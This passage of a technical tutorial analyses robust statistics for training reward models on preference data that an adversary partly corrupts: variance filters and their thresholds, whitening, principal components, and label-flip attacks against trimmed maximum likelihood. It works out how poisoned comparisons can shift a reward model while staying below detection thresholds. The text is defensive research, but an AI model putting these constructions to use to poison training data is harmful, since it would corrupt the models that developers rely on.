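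In the running example, suppose the adversary splits the 1,000 corrupted points into ten clusters of 100, each at distance 64 along a different orthogonal direction. Together the clusters shift the average by 0.20, and each raises the variance in its own direction from 1 to about 5. Scoring by length gives each corrupted point 1.00 and clean points between about 0.95 and 1.05. Scoring by the top eigenvector singles out only one cluster, assuming the clusters' eigenvalues differ enough to separate them. Dong and colleagues' method, with α = 4 and all eigenvalues divided by the largest as in their experiments, gives points in every cluster about 23 and clean points about 1, so it finds all ten clusters in a single round of scoring.

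Dong and colleagues prove that a refined version, which also uses the scores from earlier rounds, needs on the order of (log d)² rounds. For 4,096 dimensions, (log d)² is about 69, and the proof allows a constant multiple of that. The refined version's error is of the same order as the filter's.

In their synthetic tests with 128 dimensions and 20% corrupted points, the advantage over top-eigenvector scoring grew as the corrupted points occupied more directions. The best α also fell because more directions needed weight, but α = 4 gave good results throughout. All scores of this kind work best when the clean data has nearly equal variance in every direction, so the features need whitening first.

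### A threshold for few samples

The published threshold, 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), is too low for the running example. It equals 1.14 there, but the largest covariance eigenvalue of clean data is about 1.45 by chance. The filter therefore deletes clean points, and after trimming one direction it moves on to another, because more than a thousand eigenvalues of the clean sample exceed 1.14. As points are removed, chance variation also pushes the largest eigenvalues higher. Clean data would pass the test only with about 920,000 comparisons, nine times as many as the example has.

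Anderson and Phillips replace the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where t sets a safety margin. For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, they prove that the largest eigenvalue of the clean sample stays below this value with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−t²/8), provided that t is at least 5, n is at least 16 and d is at most 16n. They use t = 10, which leaves a chance of about one in 90,000 that clean data fails the test. For the running example the threshold becomes 1.52. Clean data passes, and the planted cluster, at 41.5, is still far above it.

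The corrected threshold depends on the sample size but not on ε, so it falls towards 1 as n grows. In 4,096 dimensions it drops below 1.14 at about 1.2 million comparisons. Beyond that it may be too strict, because corrupted points within the normal tails can keep the variance above the threshold without giving the filter a good cutoff. The original threshold would be better for a data set that large.

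Anderson and Phillips compared the two thresholds on normal data in 500 dimensions with 10% of the points corrupted. With n = 500, the original threshold is 1.69, the largest clean eigenvalue is about 4 and the corrected threshold is about 6. The table gives the distance from the true mean, averaged over five runs. The last row gives the calculated error for the clean points alone.

| Method | Error, n = 500 | Error, n = 200 |
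|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Lai, Rao and Vempala's method | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| Average of the clean points only | 1.05 | 1.67 |

With the original threshold, both methods do several times worse than no defence. A clean point lies about √500 = 22.4 from the mean, so an error of 20.8 suggests that entropy scoring had deleted nearly every point. Anderson and Phillips confirm that the uncorrected methods keep pruning until very few points remain. As n increases, the uncorrected methods abruptly start to work and do about as well as the corrected ones.

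With the corrected threshold, both methods come within a few hundredths of the clean average. They also did so in further tests with a tight cluster at distance √d and with a mixture of obvious and subtle outliers. These tests went up to about 1,000 dimensions, a quarter of the running example's dimension. Above that, support for the method comes only from the formula.

The methods did less well when the adversary deleted the most extreme clean points along one direction. No method matched the clean average, and the corrected filter did about as well as the plain average. Deleting extreme points lowers the variance, so a filter that looks for excess variance can't detect it. The damage is limited, though, because deleting the top 1% of a normal distribution along one direction moves its mean by only 0.027 standard deviations.

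The robust methods had mixed results when the clean data wasn't normally distributed. When it had very heavy tails, they beat the average of the clean points, because deleting extreme points helps there even without an adversary. When it formed three separate normal clusters, the filter got much worse as corruption increased, possibly because it deleted one of the clean clusters. This could matter for preference data that mixes coding, chat and safety prompts if their feature differences form separate groups. The plain filter also had trouble in tests on language-model embeddings.

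A threshold also requires the developer to know how much clean data varies. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, object that a developer may have no clean data to learn this from. Their algorithm, RandEigen, filters the gradients of neural networks during training and checks whether the filtering has converged instead of using a fixed threshold. An adversary who knows a fixed threshold can also place points so that the eigenvalue stays just below it. Lee and colleagues report that RandEigen withstood a published attack of this kind. Their proof requires ε below 1/12, although in experiments the method still worked with 20% corruption.

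### Shifts that stay below the threshold

How much room the corrected threshold leaves the adversary depends on whether the adversary sees the clean data before choosing a direction.

Suppose the corrupted points add variance s along some direction. Random matrix theory describes the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix in a closely related model, where normally distributed data has variance 1 + s in one direction and 1 in every other. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that below a critical value of s, the extra variance isn't expected to change the distribution of the eigenvalues. Above it, one eigenvalue separates from the rest. This is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. For n samples in d dimensions, *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) gives the critical value as √(d/n).

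In the running example √(d/n) is 0.20. A shift of δ adds variance of about δ²/ε, so the largest eigenvalue shows no trace of the attack as long as

δ < √(ε√(d/n)) ≈ 0.045.

This estimate is heuristic because the theory assumes normally distributed data with higher variance in one direction, but the 1,000 points the adversary adds need not be normally distributed. Other tests might catch them. For example, a search for duplicates will find the points if they are copies of one comparison.

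The corrected threshold of 1.52 is above the 1.45 that clean data reaches, so an eigenvalue can separate without triggering the filter. Past the critical value, the largest eigenvalue is about (1 + s)(1 + d/(ns)), which reaches 1.52 when s is 0.37, corresponding to a shift of 0.06.

An adversary who sees the clean data can do better by using the direction in which the sample varies least. The earlier estimate for that attack was a shift of about 0.09, and the safety margin in the corrected threshold barely changes it. Deleting clean points could increase the shift slightly. The corrected filter therefore reduces the shift from the cluster attack from 0.64 to between 0.05 and 0.09, while the best possible method would leave about 0.01 or 0.02.

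A developer who suspects an attacker of a particular aim can do much better by testing for it directly. Along one direction fixed in advance, the variance of 100,000 clean points fluctuates by about √(2/n) = 0.0045. An attack at the edge of the BBP transition adds 0.20, 45 times as much. To check whether an attack promotes a brand, for example, the developer could add a sentence of praise to ordinary responses, measure the average change in their features and check the variance along that change. Even thousands of such checks would produce few false alarms. The developer still needs the filter for attacks they didn't think to test for.

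### Choosing ε when it is unknown

A developer rarely knows what fraction ε of the comparisons is corrupted. This matters less for the corrected filter because its threshold doesn't contain ε, but Anderson and Phillips still use an assumed value of ε to decide how much to delete. Their version of entropy scoring removes a fraction ε/2 of the points in each round, and for data that isn't normally distributed, it stops once it has removed more than 2ε in total. When they varied the true fraction and kept the assumed one fixed, the best methods' results changed little as long as the assumed value was at least as large as the true one.

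Many other robust methods have a proved error bound f(β) that grows with β, the assumed fraction of corrupted points, and no guarantee if β is too small. In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) show how to choose β without knowing the true fraction. They run the method for a series of guesses, such as 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and keep the smallest guess β̂ whose estimate is within f(β) + f(β̂) of the estimate for every larger guess β.

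If the true fraction ε is among the guesses, the resulting error is at most three times the error bound the method would have had with ε known. Every guess of at least ε gives an estimate within its stated error of the truth, so these estimates are all consistent with one another. The true fraction therefore passes the test, and β̂ can't be larger than ε. The chosen estimate is then within f(β̂) + f(ε) ≤ 2f(ε) of the estimate for ε, which is within f(ε) of the truth.

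Jain and colleagues also give a rule that guarantees a factor of two, which they show is the best possible. The rule draws a ball of radius f(β) around each estimate and picks a point that lies in all the balls from some guess upwards. Such a point can be hard to find when there are many dimensions.

In the running example, this procedure would give a worse guarantee than cautiously assuming ε = 10%. The error f must include the sampling error of 0.20, which doesn't depend on ε. Leaving out constants, f is 0.22 at ε = 1% and 0.35 at ε = 10%. The procedure guarantees an error of at most three times the 1% figure, or about 0.67, while assuming 10% guarantees 0.35. Selecting ε from the data can improve the guarantee only when there are enough comparisons to make the sampling error small relative to the bias.

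*Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via $\ell_0$ Minimization* (2020) instead looks for the smallest set of points whose removal brings the covariance within bounds. The developer specifies an error tolerance rather than the corrupted fraction, and the number of samples required depends on that tolerance.

All these methods assume that the developer knows the scale of the clean data. Jain and colleagues show that no method can work unless the developer knows either this scale or the corrupted fraction ε. Suppose 90% of the values in a data set are 0 and 10% are 21. If an adversary planted the 21s, the clean data has no variance and its mean is 0. If there is no adversary, the mean is 2.1. The usual error bound, the clean data's standard deviation times √ε, is zero in both cases, but no estimate can equal both 0 and 2.1. A developer who can't bound the corrupted fraction therefore has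 to learn the variance of clean features from a source the adversary hasn't touched.

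## Preparing the features: scaling, whitening and reducing the dimension

The filter works only if clean points have variance close to 1 in every direction. If the clean variance in some direction is 50, the filter deletes clean points. In a direction where it is 0.01, an adversary with 1% of the data can hide a shift of about 0.1, which is one standard deviation of the clean data in that direction.

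The condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance divided by the smallest, determines the worst-case shift in the average, measured in standard deviations. If the features are scaled so that the largest eigenvalue is 1, the smallest is 1/κ. A filter that uses only the largest eigenvalue lets the average move by about √ε in any direction. Along the direction with the least variance, where the standard deviation is 1/√κ, this shift is about √(εκ) standard deviations.

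Whitening removes the problem if the developer knows the clean covariance. Whitening with the covariance of the whole data set instead makes every eigenvalue exactly 1, so the filter stops at once and removes nothing. In the running example, the 1,000 planted copies raise the variance along θ to about 42. Whitening with that covariance shrinks distances along θ by a factor of √42 ≈ 6.5, which brings the copies from distance 64 to about 10, well inside the clean points.

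This difficulty arises only under full corruption. An adversary who only flips labels leaves every x unchanged, so the ordinary sample covariance is safe to use.

### How uneven language-model features are

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the variance of last-layer hidden states in eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the coordinate with the most variance held about 9% of the total, and the top five held about 19%. Across models, these shares ranged from 1% to 17% and from 4% to 31%, respectively. If the variance were spread equally over 4,096 coordinates, any five would hold 0.12%.

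Researchers call such coordinates outlier dimensions. Clipping the top five at three standard deviations barely changed the models' participation ratios, which measure how evenly variance is spread. The concentration of variance therefore doesn't come from a few extreme tokens, and trimming extreme values won't remove it.

No coordinate can have more variance than the largest eigenvalue, so these shares put a ceiling on the effective rank. A top share of 9% means an effective rank of at most 1/0.09 ≈ 11, and a top share of 17% means at most 6. (Chakraborty and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, based on the entropy of the eigenvalues.)

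The participation ratio, (λ₁ + … + λ_d)²/(λ₁² + … + λ_d²), is another count of active directions, and it is never smaller than the effective rank. With 1,000 prompts, Chakraborty and colleagues found that it was about 20 for Qwen2.5-14B, or 0.4% of the 5,120 dimensions. The values varied by up to a factor of three between text collections, so a developer can't rely on published values. Features from the middle of the network would be worse, since nearly all the variance there lay along one direction in all eight models.

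*Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) plots the covariance eigenvalues for models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In these models, the leading eigenvalues fall off exponentially, followed by a long tail of small, nearly constant ones. Zang, Ning and colleagues measure the spectrum's unevenness by κ, but they first add a small constant to every eigenvalue to make the covariance invertible, so the resulting κ depends on that constant.

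The measured shares give a lower bound on κ, because the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed the average of those outside the top five. With 4,096 dimensions and the average shares of 9% and 19%, that average is 0.81/4,091, or about 0.02% of the total variance, so κ is at least 450. The lowest shares in the study give a bound of about 40, and the highest give about 1,000. If the eigenvalues keep falling after the fifth, κ is larger still. The spectrum 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, used earlier to illustrate effective rank, has similar shares (11% and 26%) and a κ of 4,096.

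These measurements are of individual tokens. A feature difference is the final state of one response minus that of another response to the same prompt. The subtraction removes whatever the responses share, such as the topic, so the spectrum of the differences could be flatter or steeper than that of individual tokens. A developer who has stored the features can compute this spectrum directly, although corrupted comparisons will affect the result.

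### Estimating the covariance from corrupted data

The covariance Σ is the average of the matrices x xᵀ, so estimating it is a mean estimation problem in d² dimensions. When d = 4,096, d² is 16.8 million, although symmetry leaves only 8.4 million distinct entries. A developer could treat each matrix as one long vector and filter as before, but the number of comparisons needed would then grow with d², even before allowing for the accuracy required. Anderson and Phillips left this problem for later work because it makes the shortage of data much worse.

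Filtering in d² dimensions controls the total error over all entries of the covariance matrix, which is more than whitening needs. Whitening only needs the variance along each direction in the original d-dimensional space to be right within a modest factor, and a number of comparisons proportional to d is enough for that in principle. Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2025), in *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator*, report that earlier methods either took exponential time or needed about εd² samples, which is 168,000 in the running example.

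A robust method has to verify that no small group of clean points contributes much of the variance along any direction, because it couldn't tell such a group from an attack. Checking every group would take far too much computation, so algorithms compute an upper bound on the variance that any group of εn points can contribute. The largest eigenvalue of the whole data set is one such bound, but it is too loose to be useful.

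Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, found a much tighter one. For normal data, their algorithm estimates the variance in every direction to within about 10% from roughly

ε² d^(2+2c) + d^(1+c)

samples, where c is a positive number that the developer can make as small as they like. Apart from the small powers, this is ε²d² + d. Lower bounds for a broad class of algorithms suggest that little improvement is possible.

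The first term exceeds the second only when ε is above 1/√d, which is about 1.6% at 4,096 dimensions. In the running example, ε²d² is 1,678, less than d itself. With c = 0.1, the whole expression comes to about 18,000, well below the 100,000 comparisons available, though this leaves out the theorem's constants and logarithmic factors. At this corruption rate, then, the running time stops a developer, rather than the supposed need for d² samples. It grows as n raised to a constant multiple of 1/c, which would mean 10⁵⁰ operations with c = 0.1 and a constant of 1.

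Duchi and colleagues give a much faster algorithm for small ε. It works as follows:

1. Split the data in half, and delete any point that is too long after whitening with the covariance of the other half.
2. Collect pairs of points whose inner product, after the same whitening, is unusually large.
3. If the collected points add little variance in every direction, return the covariance of all the points that remain.
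4. Otherwise find the direction in which they add the most, delete collected points at random with a probability that grows with their squared projection on it, and start again.

Step 2 works because corrupted points that noticeably distort the variance along a direction must lie about 1/√ε away along it, so many of them have inner products of about 1/ε with each other. The inner product of two independent clean points has magnitude about √d. The algorithm requires 1/ε to be much larger than √d, and in the running example 1/ε is 100 and √d is 64.

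That gap is too small. If the inner products of clean pairs are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 64, about 12% of them exceed 100. There are five billion pairs, so practically every clean point would end up in the collection. The corrupted fraction ε would have to be below about 0.25% for almost no clean pair to exceed 1/ε. Duchi and colleagues say that their estimator fails catastrophically once ε is of order 1/√d. If the data has only four well-behaved moments, their limit drops to order d^(−3/4), which is about 0.2% here.

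The theorems for light-tailed data also assume that the tails are light relative to the standard deviation in each direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain in their paper on sub-Gaussian distributions that ordinary sub-Gaussian data needn't satisfy this. For example, a feature for some rare topic might be ±1 in one comparison out of a thousand and zero otherwise. Its variance is about 0.001, so after whitening the nonzero values lie about 32 standard deviations from zero, where a filter can easily remove them as corruption. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, an adversary who replaces the 100 with nonzero values removes everything the data contained about the feature.

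### What a large condition number costs in regression

A developer could skip whitening and try to fit the parameter robustly in the original coordinates. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, analyse this for linear regression, where each observation is a number equal to θ·x plus noise with standard deviation σ. The features are normally distributed with an unknown covariance, and the adversary replaces whole observations. The table gives their summary of what is known about the whitened error, with constants and logarithms left out and the running example's numbers added.

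| Method | Observations | d = 4,096, ε = 1% | Error | Largest κ at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential time | d/ε² | 41 million | σε | no limit |
| Polynomial time | d²/ε² | 168 billion | σε log(1/ε) | no limit |
| Fast, 2020 and 2021 | d/ε | 410,000 | σκ√ε | 10 |
| Fast, 2021 | d²/ε³ | 17 trillion | σ√(εκ) | 100 |
| Adil and colleagues | d/ε⁴ | 410 billion | σ√(εκ) | 100 |

The fast methods depend on κ because they never whiten. One example is gradient descent with a robust average of the gradients in place of the ordinary one. If the features are scaled so that the largest eigenvalue of Σ is 1, and the current estimate is a distance D from θ, the robust average can be wrong by about √ε·D. The true gradient is Σ times the remaining error, so its length is only D/κ when that error lies along the direction with the least variance. Descent makes progress there only if √ε·D is smaller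 than D/κ, which requires ε to be below about 1/κ². A 2021 analysis measured the error in the whitened norm instead and relaxed this to ε below about 1/κ, but it requires many more samples.

Adil and colleagues prove that the same algorithm, which alternates between fitting the regression and filtering, needs fewer samples than that analysis required. The earlier proof needed a bound that held in all directions at once, but the bound's failure probability fell only as e^(−n/d), so n had to be about d². The new proof uses a special property of normal data, that projections onto perpendicular directions are independent, to make the failure probability small enough for n proportional to d.

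This is a large improvement for fixed ε and growing d, but not at the running example's size. Because of the factor 1/ε⁴, the new bound is 410 billion observations, more than twice the 168 billion for the polynomial-time method with no restriction on κ. The new bound is smaller only when ε is above 1/√d. However, the new algorithm runs in time nearly linear in the size of the data.

The restriction on κ is just as serious. At ε = 1%, the condition εκ ≲ 1 limits κ to about 100, and at that limit the error is already of order σ. At κ = 450, the lower bound on κ from the average measured shares, the condition limits ε to about 0.22%, or 220 corrupted comparisons out of 100,000.

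Adil and colleagues also give two kinds of evidence that fast algorithms can't do much better. The first concerns statistical-query algorithms, which see the data only through averages of functions of single observations. When εκ is below a constant, any efficient algorithm of this kind with error well below σ√(εκ) must ask for an average so precise that computing it takes about

d²/(√κ · e^(O(1/ε)))

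observations. At ε = 1% the exponential factor is around e¹⁰⁰, so the bound is empty. Adil and colleagues say that it is informative when ε is at least of order 1/log d, which is about 12% at 4,096 dimensions.

The second covers larger values of εκ and tests based on low-degree polynomials in the data, a class that includes many spectral methods. It suggests that an efficient algorithm needs at least about min(dε²κ², ε²d²) observations to do substantially better than always guessing θ = 0. In its construction, the clean data has one hidden direction with variance 1/κ, and the response depends only on that direction. The adversary adds points that raise the direction's variance to 1 and cancel its correlation with the response, so that simple statistics of the data look like pure noise. Such points exist only if εκ is at least 1 − ε.

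This bound applies only when ε is well above 1/√d, so it does not apply at 1% either. At ε = 10% and κ = 450 it would be about 168,000 observations, more than the example has. For a developer with 1% corruption, the problem is instead that no algorithm with a practical running time has a guarantee that holds at these values of n and κ.

Covariance estimation doesn't use the labels, so those results apply unchanged to a reward model fitted by logistic regression, provided the features satisfy the assumptions. A rough argument suggests that the dependence on κ carries over too. When the largest eigenvalue is 1, the robust average of the logistic gradients is wrong by at most about √ε, which leads to a whitened error of up to order √(εκ) in the fitted parameter.

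The evidence of hardness carries over to Thurstone's model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. If we keep only the sign of each response in a linear regression with normal noise, the signs follow Thurstone's model with parameter θ/σ, and the corrupted fraction is unchanged. An efficient algorithm that robustly fitted Thurstone's model too well would therefore also detect the hidden signal in the linear problem. But the sample bound of d/ε⁴ would need a new proof for logistic labels or for features that aren't normally distributed.

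### Preparing features without a guarantee

No theorem covers the running example, so a developer has to choose between methods that each have a drawback. The numbers below compare these methods and are calculated for a spectrum in which the top eigenvalue accounts for 9% of the variance, the top five together account for 19%, and the remaining 4,091 are equal at about 0.02% each.

The simplest choice is to divide all the features by one number, so that the largest eigenvalue is 1. This leaves κ at 450, and the filter misses even the crude attack it was designed to catch. An adversary who plants 1,000 copies of a vector of ordinary length along a direction in the tail adds variance equal to 1% of the total. That is fifty times the clean variance in that direction, but far below the 9% the filter allows. The average moves by 0.7 clean standard deviations along that direction. Longer vectors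 could move it by about 2 without triggering the filter, though a check on length would catch them.

A better choice is to estimate the covariance from feature differences the adversary hasn't touched, which don't need labels. A developer can take trusted prompts, generate two responses to each with their own models, and run the backbone once on each response. With 100,000 such pairs, errors in the estimated covariance raise the largest eigenvalue of clean, whitened comparisons from about 1.45 to 1.79, so the filter's threshold has to rise too. With a million pairs, the largest eigenvalue is only about 1.48.

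This approach requires the trusted pairs to resemble the honest part of the purchased data. If annotators submit many coding problems and the trusted prompts contain few, honest comparisons will have excess variance along the directions that distinguish code, and the filter will delete them. If the trusted pairs vary more than the honest comparisons, an adversary can shift the average further without triggering the filter. For example, when the trusted pairs have twice the variance, an adversary with 1% of the data can shift the average by about 0.1 standard deviations without pushing the variance above 1.

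Whitening can also inflate the variance along some directions when the trusted sample is small. With 5,000 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, chance makes the estimated variance along some direction less than 1% of the true variance, and whitening then inflates that direction's variance more than a hundredfold. Ridge-regularised whitening prevents this by adding a constant α to every eigenvalue of the estimated covariance Σ̂. It multiplies x by (Σ̂ + αI)^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix. Directions with variance far above α end up with variance near 1, while those with variance far below α still have low variance relative to the others.

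Setting α to ten times the tail eigenvalues reduces κ from 450 to 11. Underestimating the tail variance by 99% then changes the scaled variance there by only about 10%. But the adversary can then hide a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations along a tail direction, even when the developer knows the covariance exactly.

The size of α matters a great deal. Zang and colleagues smooth the covariance by mixing 10% of it with 90% of a matrix whose eigenvalues all equal the largest one. That suits their purpose of comparing language models, but the smoothed eigenvalues differ by at most 11%, so whitening with them would do little more than divide every feature by the same number.

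### Keeping only the leading components

The developer can also discard most directions. Principal component analysis finds the k eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues, and the fit uses only the projections onto them. If k = 100 and the developer whitens the projections, the sampling error of the average drops from 0.20 to 0.03. The largest eigenvalue of clean data falls to about 1.06, which is below the published filter threshold of 1.14, so the threshold works without correction. A typical whitened vector has length about 10 instead of 64, so a cluster of 1,000 copies of such a vector can shift the average by only 0.1.

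Even the covariance becomes easier to estimate from corrupted data. Clean pairs now have inner products of about 10, far below 1/ε = 100, as Duchi and colleagues' algorithm requires.

The projection loses any reward that lies outside the k components. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give some evidence of how much that might be. They computed the principal components of 550,000 differences between preferred and rejected responses, then used each component by itself as a reward. With an eight-billion-parameter backbone, the first component scored the better response higher 86.9% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 86.2% for a linear head trained on the same data. With a two-billion-parameter backbone, the figures were 73.5% and 73.3%.

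Some later components beat the trained head on particular qualities. On linguistic creativity, the 38th component of the larger model reached 98.1%, against 87.5% for the trained head. On reasoning, the 33rd component of the smaller model reached 82.1%, against 75.9%. Keeping only the first ten components would therefore match the trained head's overall score but could lose much of the information that distinguishes a creative answer from a dull one.

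Luo and colleagues tested only the first 100 components, so their results don't show whether later ones are useful. They also picked the best component for each quality after seeing the scores, which biases the scores of the chosen components upward, and some categories had little more than 80 examples. Both backbones were already reward models, and their training probably made preference a major source of variance. This may not be true of a general-purpose language model.

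Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for expecting preference to follow the principal components, but it has a sign error. They approximate the logistic weight 1 − σ(u) for small u by ½ + cu and treat c as positive, although c is −¼. With the right sign, and with the differences centred as they assume, the likelihood for a θ of fixed length is highest along the direction with the least variance. Only the experiments therefore support favouring the leading components.

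The adversary can also influence which components the developer keeps. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so that the hundredth holds about 0.11% of the total variance. The adversary can add that much variance along any chosen direction by planting 112 copies of a vector of ordinary length among 100,000 comparisons. With all 1,000 copies, that direction would rank about eleventh. An analysis of the corrupted data would then keep the planted direction and discard a component of the clean data in its place.

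Computing the components from trusted pairs prevents this. An attack along a discarded direction then has no effect on the fit, and the adversary has to work within the k directions where the filter is most sensitive. To choose k, the developer can fit the reward on different numbers of components and compare the fits' accuracy on a small set of comparisons with trusted labels. If accuracy on some kind of prompt is still rising at k = 100, projecting onto 100 components discards directions that affect the reward on those prompts.

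## Fitting the reward when only the preference labels are corrupted

An adversary who can only flip labels can't plant long vectors along a chosen direction. Flipped labels can still distort a reward model, but they do much less harm than planted responses, and a variance filter can't detect them.

The figures for the running example are again for the idealised case with normal, whitened features and a true θ of length 1, and they exclude sampling error unless otherwise stated.

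### Labels affect the fit only through an average

The simplest estimator is the average of label times feature difference,

m = (1/n)(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ).

Honest annotators prefer the first response with probability σ(θ·x), so the expected label for a given x is 2σ(θ·x) − 1. If the features are normally distributed, integration by parts gives the expected value of m as

2E[σ′(θ·x)] · Σθ,

where σ′(z) = σ(z)σ(−z) is the slope of the logistic function. The factor in front is a single number, so Σ⁻¹m points along θ, and learning the reward up to its scale becomes a problem of estimating a mean. In the running example this factor is 0.41. The sampling error of m is 0.20, which puts the estimate about 26 degrees away from θ.

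When the features are not normally distributed, Σ⁻¹m can point in a different direction. But m still matters, because the log-likelihood of any logistic regression without an intercept can be rewritten as

L(θ) = ½ θ·m − (1/n)[log(2 cosh(θ·x₁/2)) + … + log(2 cosh(θ·xₙ/2))].

The term in brackets contains no labels, so two data sets with the same feature differences and the same m give the same fitted reward. Flipped labels can therefore change the fit only by changing m.

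### Flips are invisible to a variance filter

Flipping a label turns yx into −yx, but (yx)(yx)ᵀ equals xxᵀ either way, so flips don't change the second moment of yx. The covariance of yx is this second moment minus mmᵀ, so its largest eigenvalue can't exceed that of the second moment, however many labels the adversary flips. Flipping all 100,000 labels would leave the covariance the filter uses unchanged.

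Each flip moves m by only 2/n times an honest feature difference, though. Suppose the adversary wants to push m along a direction v at right angles to θ. The best choice is to flip the 1,000 comparisons whose yx points furthest against v. The most extreme 1% on one side of a normal distribution average 2.67 standard deviations, so the shift is

2 × 0.01 × 2.67 = 0.053.

This number doesn't depend on d, unlike the shift of 0.64 from planted comparisons.

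With only 100,000 comparisons, the flipped vectors' random components in the other 4,095 directions don't cancel completely, and they bring the total displacement to about 0.07. An adversary who searches the data for the best set of flips could cause a larger displacement, but by a union bound over all sets of 1,000 comparisons, the total stays below about 0.12.

### From the average to the fitted weights

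To estimate how a shift in m changes the logistic regression fit, we can divide the change in the gradient by the curvature of the log-likelihood. The gradient changes by half the shift in m, or 0.027. The curvature along v is E[σ′(θ·x)] = 0.21, and flips don't affect it because it doesn't depend on the labels. The fitted weight along v therefore moves from 0 to about 0.13. The averaging estimator, rescaled to estimate θ, has the same error, since 0.053/0.41 is also about 0.13.

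The fit's sampling error is about 0.45 in total but only 0.007 along v, where the bias is eighteen times larger.

No method could do much better than the ordinary fit against this adversary, for the same reason as in mean estimation. If two candidate true parameters are 0.12 apart along v, flipping 1% of the labels in each case can make their preference probabilities identical, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.06 in one case. The ordinary fit's error is about twice this minimum.

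Reversing the reward takes many more flips. To bring the fitted weight along θ down to zero, the adversary has to flip about 10,300 labels, the 10% that most support θ. An adversary who writes the responses can bring it to zero with about 640 planted comparisons.

These reassuring figures depend on three assumptions.

The 0.027 bound on the gradient shift assumes light-tailed features. If the features have only bounded variance, the worst 1% of comparisons can shift the gradient by up to √ε = 0.10. The rare-topic feature described earlier is nonzero in only 100 comparisons, so flipping those 100 labels reverses the learned preference on that topic.

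**Good coverage.** The shift of 0.13 is measured in whitened coordinates. Along a direction where x has variance 0.0002, this is a change of about 9 in the raw weight, so a new response that differs a lot along that direction would get a badly wrong score.

**Moderate length of θ.** When θ is long, the model assigns most comparisons a probability near 0 or 1, and the likelihood has little curvature. If θ has length 10, honest annotators pick the better response nearly 95% of the time. Flipping the 1% of labels that most support θ cuts its fitted length from 10 to about 4.

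### Trimmed maximum likelihood

A natural defence is to ignore comparisons whose labels are implausible under the model. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, analyse an estimator that drops these comparisons. It chooses θ and a set of (1 − ε)n comparisons together to maximise the likelihood of that set. Alternatives include losses that cap the influence of each comparison, and ℓ1-penalised offsets that let the model fit a few implausible labels separately.

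Searching over all sets is infeasible, so the algorithm alternates:

1. Start with θ̂ = 0.
2. Compute the probability σ(yθ̂·x) that the current model gives to each annotator's choice, and keep the (1 − ε)n comparisons with the highest probabilities.
3. Refit θ̂ by maximum likelihood on those comparisons, allowing only vectors of length at most R.
4. Stop if the refit raised the average log-likelihood by less than about ε². Otherwise go back to step 2.

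The published algorithm first discards the εn largest responses. This protects regressions on counts, where one corrupted response can be very large, but it doesn't help when every label is +1 or −1.

The algorithm starts at θ̂ = 0, where every choice has probability one half, so the first set of comparisons it keeps is arbitrary and the first refit is close to ordinary logistic regression. After that, it drops the comparisons with the most negative margins yθ̂·x, where the margin is the reward difference in favour of the response the annotator chose.

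### Why every stopping point is close to θ

The alternation can stop at a set and a θ̂ that don't jointly maximise the likelihood. Awasthi and colleagues prove that θ̂ is still close to the true θ wherever the algorithm stops.

Let D be the distance from θ̂ to θ. If the average gradient over the kept set still had a component G pointing from θ̂ towards θ, a step in that direction would raise the average log-likelihood by an amount of order G². The algorithm stopped because it could gain no more than about ε², so G is at most of order ε. (When D itself is smaller than ε, there is nothing left to prove.)

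This small gradient is the sum of three parts:

- The honest comparisons pull θ̂ towards θ with a strength of at least cD, where c is a constant that depends on the curvature.
- Their random disagreements almost cancel at the true θ. Since the features are sub-Gaussian, removing a small fraction of the comparisons upsets this balance by at most order ε log(1/ε).
- The flipped comparisons that survived trimming can pull the other way, by at most order ε log(1/ε).

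The last bound uses two facts. First, the adversary didn't choose x, so even the most extreme εn feature differences have limited projections on any direction. Second, the flipped comparisons that remain must fit θ̂ at least as well as the uncorrupted ones the algorithm dropped, since otherwise swapping them would have raised the likelihood. Together the three parts give cD ≤ C·ε log(1/ε) for some constant C, so the error D is at most of order ε log(1/ε).

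At ε = 1%, this is 0.046, ignoring constant factors. Awasthi and colleagues assume that θ has bounded length and that n is at least of order d/ε², which is 41 million comparisons in the running example. They bound the number of rounds by 1/ε², or 10,000, and each round requires a complete logistic regression.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the condition number κ. The developer can whiten x with the ordinary sample covariance, and the error bound then holds in the whitened norm.

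### When trimming improves on the ordinary fit

For binary labels, the ordinary fit already has a guarantee at least as good as the trimmed fit's. The gap between a label and its predicted probability is at most 1, so the proof doesn't need trimming to rule out huge residuals. Under the same assumptions, flipped labels change the ordinary fit's gradient by at most order ε√log(1/ε). Dividing by the curvature gives an error bound of the same order, which is smaller than the proved bound for the trimmed fit by a factor of √log(1/ε). Trimming does improve the rate in linear or Poisson regression, where a single corrupted response can be arbitrarily large.

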